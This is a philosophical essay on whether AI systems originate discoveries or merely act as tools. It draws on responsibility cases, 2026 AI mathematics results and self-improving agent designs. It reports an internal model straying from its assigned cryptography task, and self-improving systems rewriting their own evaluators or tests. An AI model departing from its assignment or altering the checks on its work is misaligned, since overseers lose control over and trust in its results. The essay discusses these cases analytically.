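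Mele is undecided about the first premise. Philosophers who think responsibility is compatible with determinism have to reject one of the premises. Those who give a "hard-line" reply reject the first and insist that Ernie is responsible because he has everything a responsible person needs. Those who give a "soft-line" reply accept that Ernie is not responsible but say something about his history sets him apart from the rest of us.

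Fischer takes the hard line by starting from an ordinary conception. John and Mary use contraception, it fails, and they have Ernie, who performs the same act thirty years later. If people can be responsible in a deterministic universe, this Ernie seems to be. Fischer then changes the parents' intentions, so that they wanted a baby, or had detailed hopes for him, or even conceived him at that moment because they believed it would lead to this act. None of these changes seems to affect whether Ernie is responsible as an adult, and Fischer sees no reason why replacing the parents with Diana should. He concedes that someone who starts with Diana can reason in the opposite direction, and calls the result a stalemate.

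According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, one prominent soft-line reply is that responsibility requires the absence of intentional manipulation. Deery and Nahmias also give a soft-line reply, because Diana is the source of what Ernie does under their test for the causal source of an action. Mickelson's diagnosis is instead that Ernie lacks free will because he did not create himself in the way that freedom requires, and that determinism is irrelevant. This would do little to help a defender of the tool argument, because the engineers didn't create themselves either.

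Diana is also a poor model for B's developers, because she knows exactly what Ernie will do. A case by the philosopher Derk Pereboom comes closer. In it, neuroscientists program a man, Plum, at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, intending this to lead him to kill another person, White. Pereboom thinks Plum is not responsible, and that it makes no difference whether the programming happened seconds or decades before the killing. The neuroscientists are fallible, as real designers are, but they still intended a particular killing, whereas B's developers had no particular housing in mind.

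### How a designed agent could be responsible

In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) argues, against Hakli and Mäkelä, that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility. He identifies cases like Ernie's as the closest parallel to a designed machine. He works out what each of the main replies to those cases implies for artificial agents, and argues that every one leaves room for a responsible designed agent. The replies differ in how severely they constrain the designer.

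Gudmunsen's earlier doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), shows where such constraints might come from, though it is more cautious about most existing systems. It explains that for philosophers such as Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson, only an agent's present characteristics matter, so a designer who builds the right capacities has built a responsible agent. Fischer thinks history matters too, but he distinguishes between overriding an existing person's mind and making a new one. The dean interfered with values Beth already had, whereas there was no earlier Ernie for Diana to interfere with. Fischer's view therefore gives a designer nearly as much freedom as Frankfurt's does.

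Gudmunsen's view in the thesis is stricter. He shares the intuition that Ernie is not responsible, and proposes that an agent lacks autonomy over an action if another agent's action is its causal source. He concludes that most design undermines autonomy, but not all. Designers could leave a system's behaviour to random or evolutionary processes, so that no person's decision is the source of what it does. If Diana cared about only one of Ernie's acts and otherwise gave him the features he would have had through an ordinary conception, he would lack autonomy over that act but could still be responsible in general.

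Even under this stricter rule, developers who wanted only a working housing have a weak claim to the ribs. There might be many other reasons why B is not responsible, but the fact that someone designed it would not be enough.

Courtenage's position (*Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, 2023) is closer to Hakli and Mäkelä's. He compares design to covert manipulation, and distinguishes restricting what someone can choose from controlling how they choose. Suppose a manipulator secretly blocks every option except those that hurt a certain victim. The person choosing may still be responsible, because they may have wanted to hurt the victim anyway. But if the manipulator plants that desire, the person is not responsible. Courtenage argues that designers both restrict a machine's options and control how it chooses, because otherwise they couldn't rely on it to achieve their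 goal. Adding a random element doesn't free the machine from their control, since they also decided that it would act on the random result.

Companies have founders and charters, so they are designed too. Courtenage thinks they can still be responsible because their human members have wills that the founders did not design. For machines he allows one possible exception, which he calls weak design. His example is a robot with the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself. Its makers give it only a broad definition of happiness and let it learn the rest from the people it meets. The designers' influence might then be slight enough to leave the robot responsible for its choices, though Courtenage doesn't say how slight it must be.

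Weak design is a more useful idea when we apply it to one feature of an output at a time. People strongly influenced the housing's purpose but only weakly influenced how its walls were stiffened. People can therefore control a system's goals tightly while controlling the details of its work very loosely.

### Evolution, parents and teachers

One objection to all arguments from design is that people didn't choose what they are like either. Evolution gave the engineers their basic drives, and parents and teachers shaped much of the rest. If B can't originate anything because earlier causes made it what it is, then neither can the engineers. Defenders of the tool argument can't accept this result, because the causes would then trace back past the engineers.

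Hakli and Mäkelä expect the objection and reply that the kind of determination matters, not the mere fact of being determined by outside causes. Gudmunsen complains that this reply doesn't identify a relevant difference between a designed agent and an ordinary human.

The most promising difference is that engineers, unlike evolution, have intentions. Engineers decide what a machine is for and build it accordingly. Natural selection can give an animal a heart that pumps blood, but nobody planned the heart. On this view, the regress stops at the engineers because nobody designed them.

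But parents have intentions too. The Hungarian teacher László Polgár planned to raise brilliant children before he had any, and his three daughters trained intensively in chess from an early age. The youngest, Judit, became a grandmaster at fifteen and later beat Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-ranked player. Her father can take some credit for her being a chess player, since he intended it. But he did not find her winning moves, and it would be strange to call her less of an originator than an opponent who had taken up chess by accident.

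This suggests that intentions matter, but that they support a claim only to what somebody intended. B's developers intended it to be good at design, so they have a claim to its skill, but not to the ribs, which they never had in mind. A parent who dictated every move through a hidden earpiece would have a claim to the moves, and a developer who trained B to return one exact drawing would have a claim to the drawing.

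The same is true of more sinister upbringings. Gudmunsen thinks a child indoctrinated by a cult from birth will probably lack autonomy over many actions and so not be responsible in general. Suppose that child grows up and composes a hymn praising the cult's leader. The devotion came from the cult, and perhaps the words did too, but if nobody had heard the melody before, the cult didn't supply it.

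A defender could answer that parents start with a child who already has a nature and can rebel, while engineers build the whole machine. Gudmunsen makes the related point that evolved drives make it harder for another agent to take over a person's behaviour, and that almost all artificial agents lack this protection. This difference is real and makes it more likely that developers' choices affect everything B does, but it doesn't follow that those choices determine the details. Developers train models partly because they can't write down a good design process themselves.

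Intention also probably isn't what makes manipulation objectionable. Gudmunsen imagines that Diana, while creating Ernie, foresees that carrying the zygote will change Mary's values and lead her to do something twenty years later. Diana doesn't intend this, but knowingly causes it. Gudmunsen thinks she has still manipulated Mary, so his rule mentions other agents' actions and not their intentions.

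Some defenders of the tool view can't use the reply from intention. Aquinas believed, as Pope Leo does, that God made human beings on purpose, so on their view people also have an intelligent maker. If Aquinas was right that the human mind still moves itself, having a maker with intentions doesn't by itself prevent something from being a source of what it does.

### Borrowed purposes

A different argument for treating machines as tools concerns meaning. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something, as a belief can be about rain. A shopping list is about milk only because people use those marks to stand for milk, so its intentionality is derived. The shopper's thought about milk doesn't seem to get its meaning from anyone else, so philosophers call its intentionality original. If B has only the derived kind, its drawing represents a pump housing only because people read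 it that way, and its apparent aim of stiffening a wall is really theirs. In a 1980 passage that Gudmunsen reprints, the philosopher John Searle wrote that whatever intentionality computers seem to have exists "solely in the minds" of their programmers and users.

Daniel Dennett challenged the distinction with a thought experiment in 1987. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to live that long is to hibernate in a chamber that will need energy and protection for centuries. You put the chamber inside a large mobile robot, because a fixed site might become dangerous. Since you will be asleep, the robot has to find energy, avoid threats and make its own plans for situations you can't foresee. It may also have to compete or cooperate with robots protecting other sleepers.

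The robot's purposes all seem to derive from your wish to stay alive. But Dennett argued that we are in the same position. He drew on the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of living things as survival machines for their genes. Natural selection favoured hunger, fear and curiosity because they helped genes get copied. If the robot's purposes are derived because it exists to preserve something else, then ours are derived too. Dennett accepted this conclusion and did not think it made our purposes less real.

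Searle answered that natural selection has no purposes to pass on, because genes don't want anything. Biologists who talk about what genes are trying to do are describing genes as if they had aims. The sleeper in Dennett's thought experiment wanted to survive, so the robot built to protect him could get its purpose from him, but humans have no such source. Searle held that human thoughts are about things because of what brains do, whatever process produced the brains. Dennett thought selection could favour a feature for a good reason even though nobody had that reason in mind, so the two disagreed about whether a mindless process can be a source of purposes.

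Searle is right that the sleeper and the genes differ in this way. But his answer gives little support to the claim that designed things originate nothing, because in the same passage he says that an artificial machine with a nervous system sufficiently like ours could think. He denies only that running the right program is enough. On his view, B would lack thoughts of its own because it is just a program running on a computer, but an artificial brain could have them even though somebody designed it.

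Knowing that an agent's purposes are derived also doesn't tell us where its ideas came from. Suppose the robot's solar panels fail in its two-hundredth year, and it works out how to draw power from a hot spring. The sleeper's wish explains why the robot needed power and whom the solution served, but the sleeper never thought of the hot spring. Similarly, people's needs may give B's drawing its purpose and even its meaning without being the source of the idea for the ribs.

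### Originating something without deserving blame

Suppose that after the brainwashing Beth writes a paper with a new argument about the nature of time. If Mele is right, she isn't autonomous in devoting her life to philosophy, and the dean should answer for what he did to her. But neither the dean nor Ann, whose values Beth now has, thought of the argument. Beth originated it, even if she can't fairly be praised or blamed for the way of life that led to it.

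A four-year-old who makes up a song is also its originator, although nobody would hold her responsible for her conduct the way they would an adult. Turing's pupil, who discovers something the teacher never communicated, doesn't need to be morally responsible to originate the discovery either. Responsibility requires some grasp of right and wrong and enough control over one's values, whereas coming up with a song or a housing seems to require much less.

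People can also be responsible for a harm without having determined its details. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, describes a care-home robot that helps residents to stand and adapts its pressure and speed to their preferences. One resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders and wrists. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Porter distinguishes whether a harm is attributable to someone, which makes it appropriate to judge them for it, from whether they are blameworthy. She attributes Tom's injury to the people who delegated the task, including those who designed and approved the robot, whether or not they chose how hard it pulled. She would blame them only if they had been negligent, had left moral values out of their risk assessment, or had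 no purpose that justified the risk.

The case of Ernie is a problem for the last two steps of the tool argument. Diana created him with one act in mind, but suppose that at twenty-five he invents a new kind of corkscrew. According to step 3, Ernie is a tool, since he acts only because Diana created him. Step 4 then implies that he didn't originate the corkscrew. But he worked it out himself, and Diana never considered it, so at least one of the two steps must be wrong.

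A defender could revise step 3 to say that Ernie isn't a tool because he also acts for his own reasons, and that B has no such reasons. The revision is sensible, and the examples of Ernie and Beth don't show that B originated the ribs, since both have human minds. But the argument now depends on whether B's process of comparing walls and rejecting the ones that bulge counts as acting for a reason, and no longer on who built B or set it going. Someone would have to examine how B works to settle whether it acts for a reason.

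## How much of recent AI discoveries came from people

Model B and its pump housing are fictional, so nobody can check where the ribs came from. But several discoveries that AI systems made in 2026 have a documented history. For each one, we can ask who chose the problem, who supplied the method and the key idea, and who checked and explained the result.

### Faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths

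3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the classical methods take about n³ steps for n points. After decades of slight improvements, many researchers assumed that no algorithm could lower either exponent, and they used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

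In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both assumptions with algorithms that lower the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. On a list of a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves only about 1% of the steps, even ignoring the algorithm's enormous overheads, so its importance is theoretical. Alman and Vassilevska Williams state on the first page that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm.

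An Anthropic employee was using Claude, in the form of an internal research model, to look into open problems in cryptography. For one of them, Claude was supposed to verify and improve cryptographic schemes that rely on a certain problem about weighted networks being hard. Instead, it developed a faster algorithm for the network problem, first for average cases and then for all cases. The session produced 16 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models write in, with no human input.

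Popa could say that looking for weaknesses is part of verifying a scheme, so Claude was still pursuing a sub-goal of the employee's. That seems fair, but the employee's request was about cryptography and did not ask for a faster way to solve 3SUM.

The method has a long human history. Other researchers had already shown that both problems reduce to a question about matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose one matrix has N rows and D columns, another has D rows and N columns, and D is much smaller than N. Their product has N² entries, but only N²/√D of them are wanted. There were two obvious ways to get them:

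- Calculate each wanted entry separately. Each takes about D steps, so the total is N²/√D × D = N²√D.
- Calculate the whole product with a method that Coppersmith published in 1982, which takes slightly more than N² steps.

Claude's algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, which is fewer than the number of entries in the full product. It starts from Coppersmith's method, which repeatedly breaks the multiplication into smaller ones using an identity that Schönhage published in 1981. Claude's version follows only the branches that lead to wanted entries. Each entry needs many branches, but with Schönhage's identity the entries share most of them, so the total stays small.

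Anthropic gave the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September 2026. They simplified it, removed its reliance on random choices, added missing citations and replaced one part with results others had already published. They also extended it to answer queries one at a time. An internal Anthropic model then verified the main results in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. Vassilevska Williams has said that she and Alman did not come up with the original proof.

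Other people have since built on the result. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presents a different 3SUM algorithm that needs no matrix multiplication and takes about five pages to explain. The paper attributes the first algorithm to "Anthropic", without specifying whether the credit belongs to the model, the employee or the company.

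### Two prompts and a student's notes

Vassilevska Williams also argues that Claude could find the algorithm only because of the field's earlier work. She had long believed that some related conjectures from 2019 were false. She had tried to refute them with the same general approach that Claude later used, but with a different identity, and failed. Her student Shyan Akmal tried a few more identities in 2022 and 2023, also without success, and wrote up the attempts, but nobody had worked on the notes since.

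After seeing Claude's proof, she tested two public models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. She gave them Akmal's notes, Coppersmith's 1982 paper and the paper that posed the conjectures. She first prompted them to refute the conjectures by combining the approach in the notes with one of the two identities in Coppersmith's paper. Fable refuted them in about 20 minutes and Opus in 27. In a second prompt, she asked whether the same approach would give a faster way to solve a problem about triangles in networks, which is another form of the matrix question. Both models found that it would, and known results then give the faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths.

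She ran each model once with the notes, and both refuted the conjectures. When she left out the notes but kept the two papers, each model failed in all three attempts. The sample is small, but it is good evidence that the notes made the difference. If someone had used these prompts to produce the original proof, its strategy would trace back to Vassilevska Williams and Akmal.

However, the internal model apparently never had the unpublished notes, and nobody helped it during the session. The experiment therefore shows that people had the strategy first, but not that Claude got it from them. When two mathematicians independently have the same idea, both originated it, even if one had it earlier.

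The experiment also lacks a comparison in which the models get the notes but not Coppersmith's paper. Vassilevska Williams points out that she already knew the paper and that earlier work on shortest paths had used it. But by the time she attached it, Claude's proof had shown that it contained the right identity, and she and Akmal had spent their earlier attempts on other identities. If the models failed without the paper, picking the identity would be a substantial part of the discovery, and Claude did that without her help.

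She thinks that she and Akmal were about an hour of Claude's time away from the result, and that other researchers may have been close too. She may well be right, in which case the proof could easily have come from somewhere else, just as the rival firm could have produced an identical pump housing. But this proof still came from the internal model's session.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that the company's AI agents had proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

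About 10,000 agents working at the same time found the proof in 88 hours. Another OpenAI model then spent 17 hours turning it into Lean code and checking it. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that executives put the cost in the millions of dollars.

OpenAI's staff guided the agents' work on the Navier–Stokes problem. They asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove that they don't. They also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. When nearly 100 agents solved that one, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best insights from each group and share them with the others.

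These decisions may have been essential, but they were mostly about where to look and what to share. OpenAI says the agents produced the mathematics that its staff passed between groups. A research director who circulates drafts between teams makes a similar contribution. Because OpenAI tried every version of the problem, its staff didn't have to guess which one would work.

Much of the strategy came from two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that most researchers were looking for singularities with computer simulations, but Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that didn't need a computer. He and Córdoba combined infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, so that the total had a singularity. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler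 equations. But combining the layers made the outside force rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one.

Using the force was unusual. According to Scientific American, most experts left it out of the problem because they assumed it made no difference to whether a singularity could form. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The agents worked out how to get from a rough force to a smooth one, which neither of them had managed to do.

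### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been attempting the same step privately for about a year with the help of Claude and Codex. By 15 August they had a proof that the Euler equations can develop a singularity under a smooth force. OpenAI began its own effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and later realised that the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge.

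Buckmaster found it suspicious that OpenAI's proof used an outside force, since he knew of hardly anyone else taking that approach. He and Alpöge had also been putting their drafts into Codex. He says OpenAI first told him that its model had received only the problem statement, and that he learned later in the call how much the staff had done. He says he doesn't know whether the company used the drafts, and he hasn't accused it of doing so.

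OpenAI maintains that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was published. It acknowledges that the pair were first to prove the Euler result with a force, and notes that its own Euler proof doesn't need one. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the approaches appeared to be different. The company initially said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI later claimed an investigation had ruled out any influence from the pair's previous two months of Codex prompts. OpenAI had not published the evidence for that claim or the agents' full logs.

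They also disagree about authorship. Buckmaster says Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, wanted to exclude Alpöge from a possible Navier–Stokes paper because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck denies trying to remove Alpöge's credit for his own work, and says Alpöge's job complicated any authorship of OpenAI's separate proof. Buckmaster says that although he had not seen the proof, OpenAI proposed that he write the paper alone and acknowledge that its model had solved the problem.

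Neither side denies that the agents produced the proof. They disagree about which people contributed to the material the agents started with, and whether any of it reached the agents improperly. If Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts influenced OpenAI's model, part of the proof would trace back to those drafts. But the drafts contained proofs that language models had generated under the pair's direction, so that part would have come partly from other machines.

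The rumour may have contributed too. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. News that someone has solved it would encourage them to spend more. The rumour gave OpenAI reason to think the effort might be worth millions of dollars, although it gave the agents no information about how the proof should go.

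### Four thousand problems, mostly with one prompt each

OpenAI's October results involved much less human direction. The company said that a single agent working from a single prompt had produced almost every result (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). It published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so the model made progress on roughly 9% of them.

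*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and a further 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean certificates accompanied 42% of the results. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

People posed the problems and chose which ones to include. But a prompt that states an open problem usually contains very little of its solution, and with only one prompt, people couldn't steer the model towards a better idea. OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the proofs. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, reasonably complains that OpenAI didn't explain its procedure or how it trained the model. Without that information, it is hard to measure the human share precisely.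 Still, it would be surprising if a procedure that OpenAI applied to thousands of problems contained the separate ideas behind hundreds of solutions.

Some of those ideas came from people we can name. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding his favourite trick in the solutions to two of the problems, which he said could not be further apart. The trick replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative". He and other mathematicians had already used the trick in published work, but applying it to these two problems was apparently new. This resembles the case in which B learns from a designer's drawings that ribs stiffen walls and then works out where a particular housing needs them.

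Tracing a discovery's sources can also reduce the share of credit due to the AI. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, who complained that someone had to reverse-engineer examples found by Claude to learn that they exploited earlier work by Elkies and Klagsbrun. A reader who saw only the finished examples could have given Claude too much credit.

### A spanning tree, a signed paper and two factored numbers

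A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without random choices. Finding such an algorithm had been an open problem for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the three said AI had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

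Researchers rarely have a reason to understate their own contribution, so this is good evidence that the ideas didn't come from the three of them. It is weaker evidence that the ideas came from the model because, as Vassilevska Williams warns, a language model can output someone else's idea without attribution.

On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, its axis stays in place. The problem asks whether every transformation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space likewise keeps some smaller part of the space within itself. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing one that doesn't. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument and that Anthropic's researchers confirmed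 it. That report matters more than the signature, since Anthropic could have put any name on the paper, just as Thaler could choose what to write on his patent forms.

People contributed more to a software result from September. An RSA number is the product of two large primes, and a common form of encryption is secure only if nobody can recover those primes. Since 2020, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had been 829 bits long. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) describes how Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits using the company's coding agent, Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896 bits using Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and ran it on idle machines. They did useful engineering, but they didn't originate the factoring method.

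The table shows who supplied what in each case.

| Case | People supplied | AI systems supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM and shortest paths | A cryptography task, earlier algorithms, simplification and extensions | The new algorithm and the Lean check |
| Navier–Stokes | The problem, the strategy of using a force, and direction of the agents | The proof with a smooth force and the Lean check |
| OpenAI's October results | The problems, the prompts and many earlier techniques | The solutions and partial solutions |
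| Minimum spanning tree | The problem, verification and simplification | The main ideas |
| Invariant subspace problem | The problem and confirmation of the argument | The counterexample |
| RSA numbers | The targets, the factoring method and the original software | The adaptation to graphics chips |

People also helped with the writing in some cases where a model found the argument. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that people used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and that the model then formalised them in Lean.

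### Learning from human work

A defender of the tool argument could accept the whole table and still say that every result is human, because the models learned mathematics from people. Vassilevska Williams holds the related view that the whole field now shares the credit for new research, because the machines draw on everyone's ideas at once.

But human mathematicians learn from the same literature. Srinivasa Ramanujan taught himself largely from a book by G. S. Carr that listed thousands of known results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) mocks a complaint that mathematicians had not asked for OpenAI's results by imagining the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had asked him to prove all his strange identities. Ramanujan might never have found those identities without Carr's book, but we don't credit them to Carr, because they weren't in it.

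Claude did not originate Schönhage's identity or Coppersmith's method, but neither was an algorithm for 3SUM. Alman and Vassilevska Williams knew this literature and had tried similar approaches without success. If the papers had already contained the algorithm in any useful sense, two of their most expert readers would probably have found it.

The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) opens with the remark, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". A human who did this would also have learned from other people's papers, and the prize committee would not have counted that against them.

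A better objection is that a model trains on far more text than anyone could read, so the decisive step might come from an obscure paper that nobody remembers. This is a good reason to search for earlier sources, as people did with the examples that used Elkies and Klagsbrun's work. But people also repeat ideas without realising it. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász describes researchers who forget a conversation and later "rediscover" what they heard in it, and compares this to a model that has the conversation in its training data. In both cases the credit belongs to an earlier person if that person had the idea, but not otherwise.

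Some AI proofs merely combine existing methods, and a defender could also argue that this separates models from mathematicians, who create new ones. But a great deal of human mathematics also combines existing methods. Buckmaster, for example, describes his work with Alpöge as completing a programme that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa began. If a person can get credit for a new step that extends someone else's method, a model can't be ruled out as the originator just because it also extended one.

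A model may also learn from more than human writing, because reward training lets it learn from its own attempts. People may write the check that scores those attempts, but a program that verifies a proof doesn't contain the proof, just as Turing's teacher can mark a pupil's discovery without having made it. The companies haven't published enough about their training to show how much of these results depended on reward training.

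Even if training on human work made every AI result a human achievement, the credit would belong to Schönhage, Coppersmith and thousands of others, most of whom never built or used an AI system. The Anthropic employee who set the cryptography task would get almost none.

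## What happens when AI systems modify themselves or build their successors

In the pump case, model A wrote the training code for model B. Suppose B then writes the training code for model C, C does the same for D, and so on, until an engineer asks A's tenth successor to design a pump housing. The people who built A may never have read any of the code used to train that successor.

The first step of the tool argument, that every chain of causes leading to an AI output begins with a human act, holds even in this case, which seems the most likely counterexample. Without A's builders there would be no tenth successor and no housing. But their influence on the housing's design can fade, and how far it fades depends on what the systems can change and what people keep fixed.

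### What changes and what people still set

Researchers use "self-improvement" for quite different things. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of change. A system can correct its current answer, alter something it keeps for later tasks, alter the procedure that proposes improvements, or alter the standard for judging them. The second kind covers both code and weights, but we separate them here because people can read code much more easily than weights. The table applies the resulting five levels to B.

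| What changes | Example | What people still set |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | B swaps flat walls for ribbed ones after a simulation | B's tools, its training procedure and the test a housing must pass |
| Code and tools | B writes itself a better program for checking walls | The training procedure, the method of improvement and the test |
| Weights | B trains on its own best housings | The method of improvement and the test |
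| The method of improvement | B rewrites the procedure that decides which changes to try | The test |
| The standard of success | B rewrites the test | The first test, and perhaps a check on later ones |

At every level, people usually also supply the computing power and can stop the process.

A system near the top of this table can still do remarkable things. DeepMind's AlphaZero changed its own weights by playing chess and Go against itself, and it found moves that nobody had given it. People had fixed the learning procedure and the rules of the games.

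Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, meaning that AI systems create better AI systems, which create better ones in turn. In all but 4, the system changed something beyond its current answer. In 14, it changed its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and 8 of those studies reported no fixed outside reference to govern the changes. These 8 matter most for the tool argument because Hilbert allowed one exception to the unbroken chain of human intention, a machine that could rewrite all of its own objectives. None of the 8 systems is clearly such a machine, since people wrote the first standard and may have kept checks that the papers don't mention.

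### Proving a change before making it

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a machine that can, in principle, change everything in the table. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on statements that refer to themselves inspired it. It is a theoretical design, and it works as follows:

1. People write a utility function, a formula that scores how well things are going. A typical one is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
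2. They load the machine with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher and a list of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the starting software, the utility function and whatever people know about the environment.
3. While the problem-solving program runs, the searcher generates possible rewrites of the software. For each one, it looks for a proof that making the rewrite now would yield more utility than leaving the software as it is.
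4. When it finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

If the machine leaves its software as it is, it continues to search for a better rewrite. If switching now would gain 5 units of utility but waiting for a better rewrite would gain 8, no valid proof can show that switching now is better. Schmidhuber therefore concludes that each rewrite is the best available, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

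The requirement of proof is also the design's weakness, because the machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove beneficial. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a realistic machine would also run out of time before proving many of the provable ones. Such proofs are mostly infeasible for modern AI systems. Another tool might improve a coding agent's performance or worsen it, and usually the only way to find out is to try.

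The Gödel machine is nevertheless a useful test case because it can replace its own utility function, but only if the new function is provably better by the old one. The justification for every later purpose therefore leads back to the formula a person wrote, which is as close as anyone has come to making Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" exact. The machine would not be an exception by Hilbert's standard, however thoroughly it rewrote itself.

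But a plan can serve someone's goal without being that person's idea, like the hot spring in Dennett's sleeper case. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a 100-year lifetime proves that it should spend ten of those years building faster hardware. Whoever wrote its utility function may never have considered that plan.

### Testing a change after making it

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with trial and error. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code around it. The agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The language model's weights never change, so the agent improves only by rewriting the surrounding code. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats this cycle 80 times:

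1. A fixed program picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few existing children, but any agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to add the feature, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts a set of coding tasks and receives a score.
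5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the program discards it.

A mediocre child agent can therefore survive and have a much better descendant many rounds later. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The model stayed the same throughout, and the gain came from the code that the agents wrote. Newer models have since come close to a perfect score on SWE-bench.

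*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists what people supplied: the first agent and its tools, the archive, the rule for picking parents, the tests, and the sandbox that confined the agents. People also chose the language model. The agents supplied the modifications, such as letting an agent view a range of lines instead of a whole file, or making it write several candidate solutions and rank them.

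Published comparisons show that the agents' changes to themselves mattered. When only the first agent could make modifications, the best SWE-bench score was 39% instead of 50%. When there was no archive and each agent could build only on the latest version, the best score was 23%. People designed the archive, so the second comparison is evidence that they contributed a lot to the final score.

The origin of the particular features is less clear. Human programmers have long used editors that show a few lines at a time, and the language model had presumably read about them, so that idea probably came from people, as the general idea of stiffening walls with ribs did. However, Li and colleagues point out that two agents that both aimed at finer-grained editing scored 23.3% and 40.5%. The human rules were the same for both, so they can't explain why one version worked so much better. The difference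 came from how the agents carried out the idea, or from chance.

### Changing the method and the standard

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could not modify its outer loop. *Hyperagents* (2026) combines the agent that does the task and the agent that modifies it in a single program, so the program can also edit its own procedure for generating improvements.

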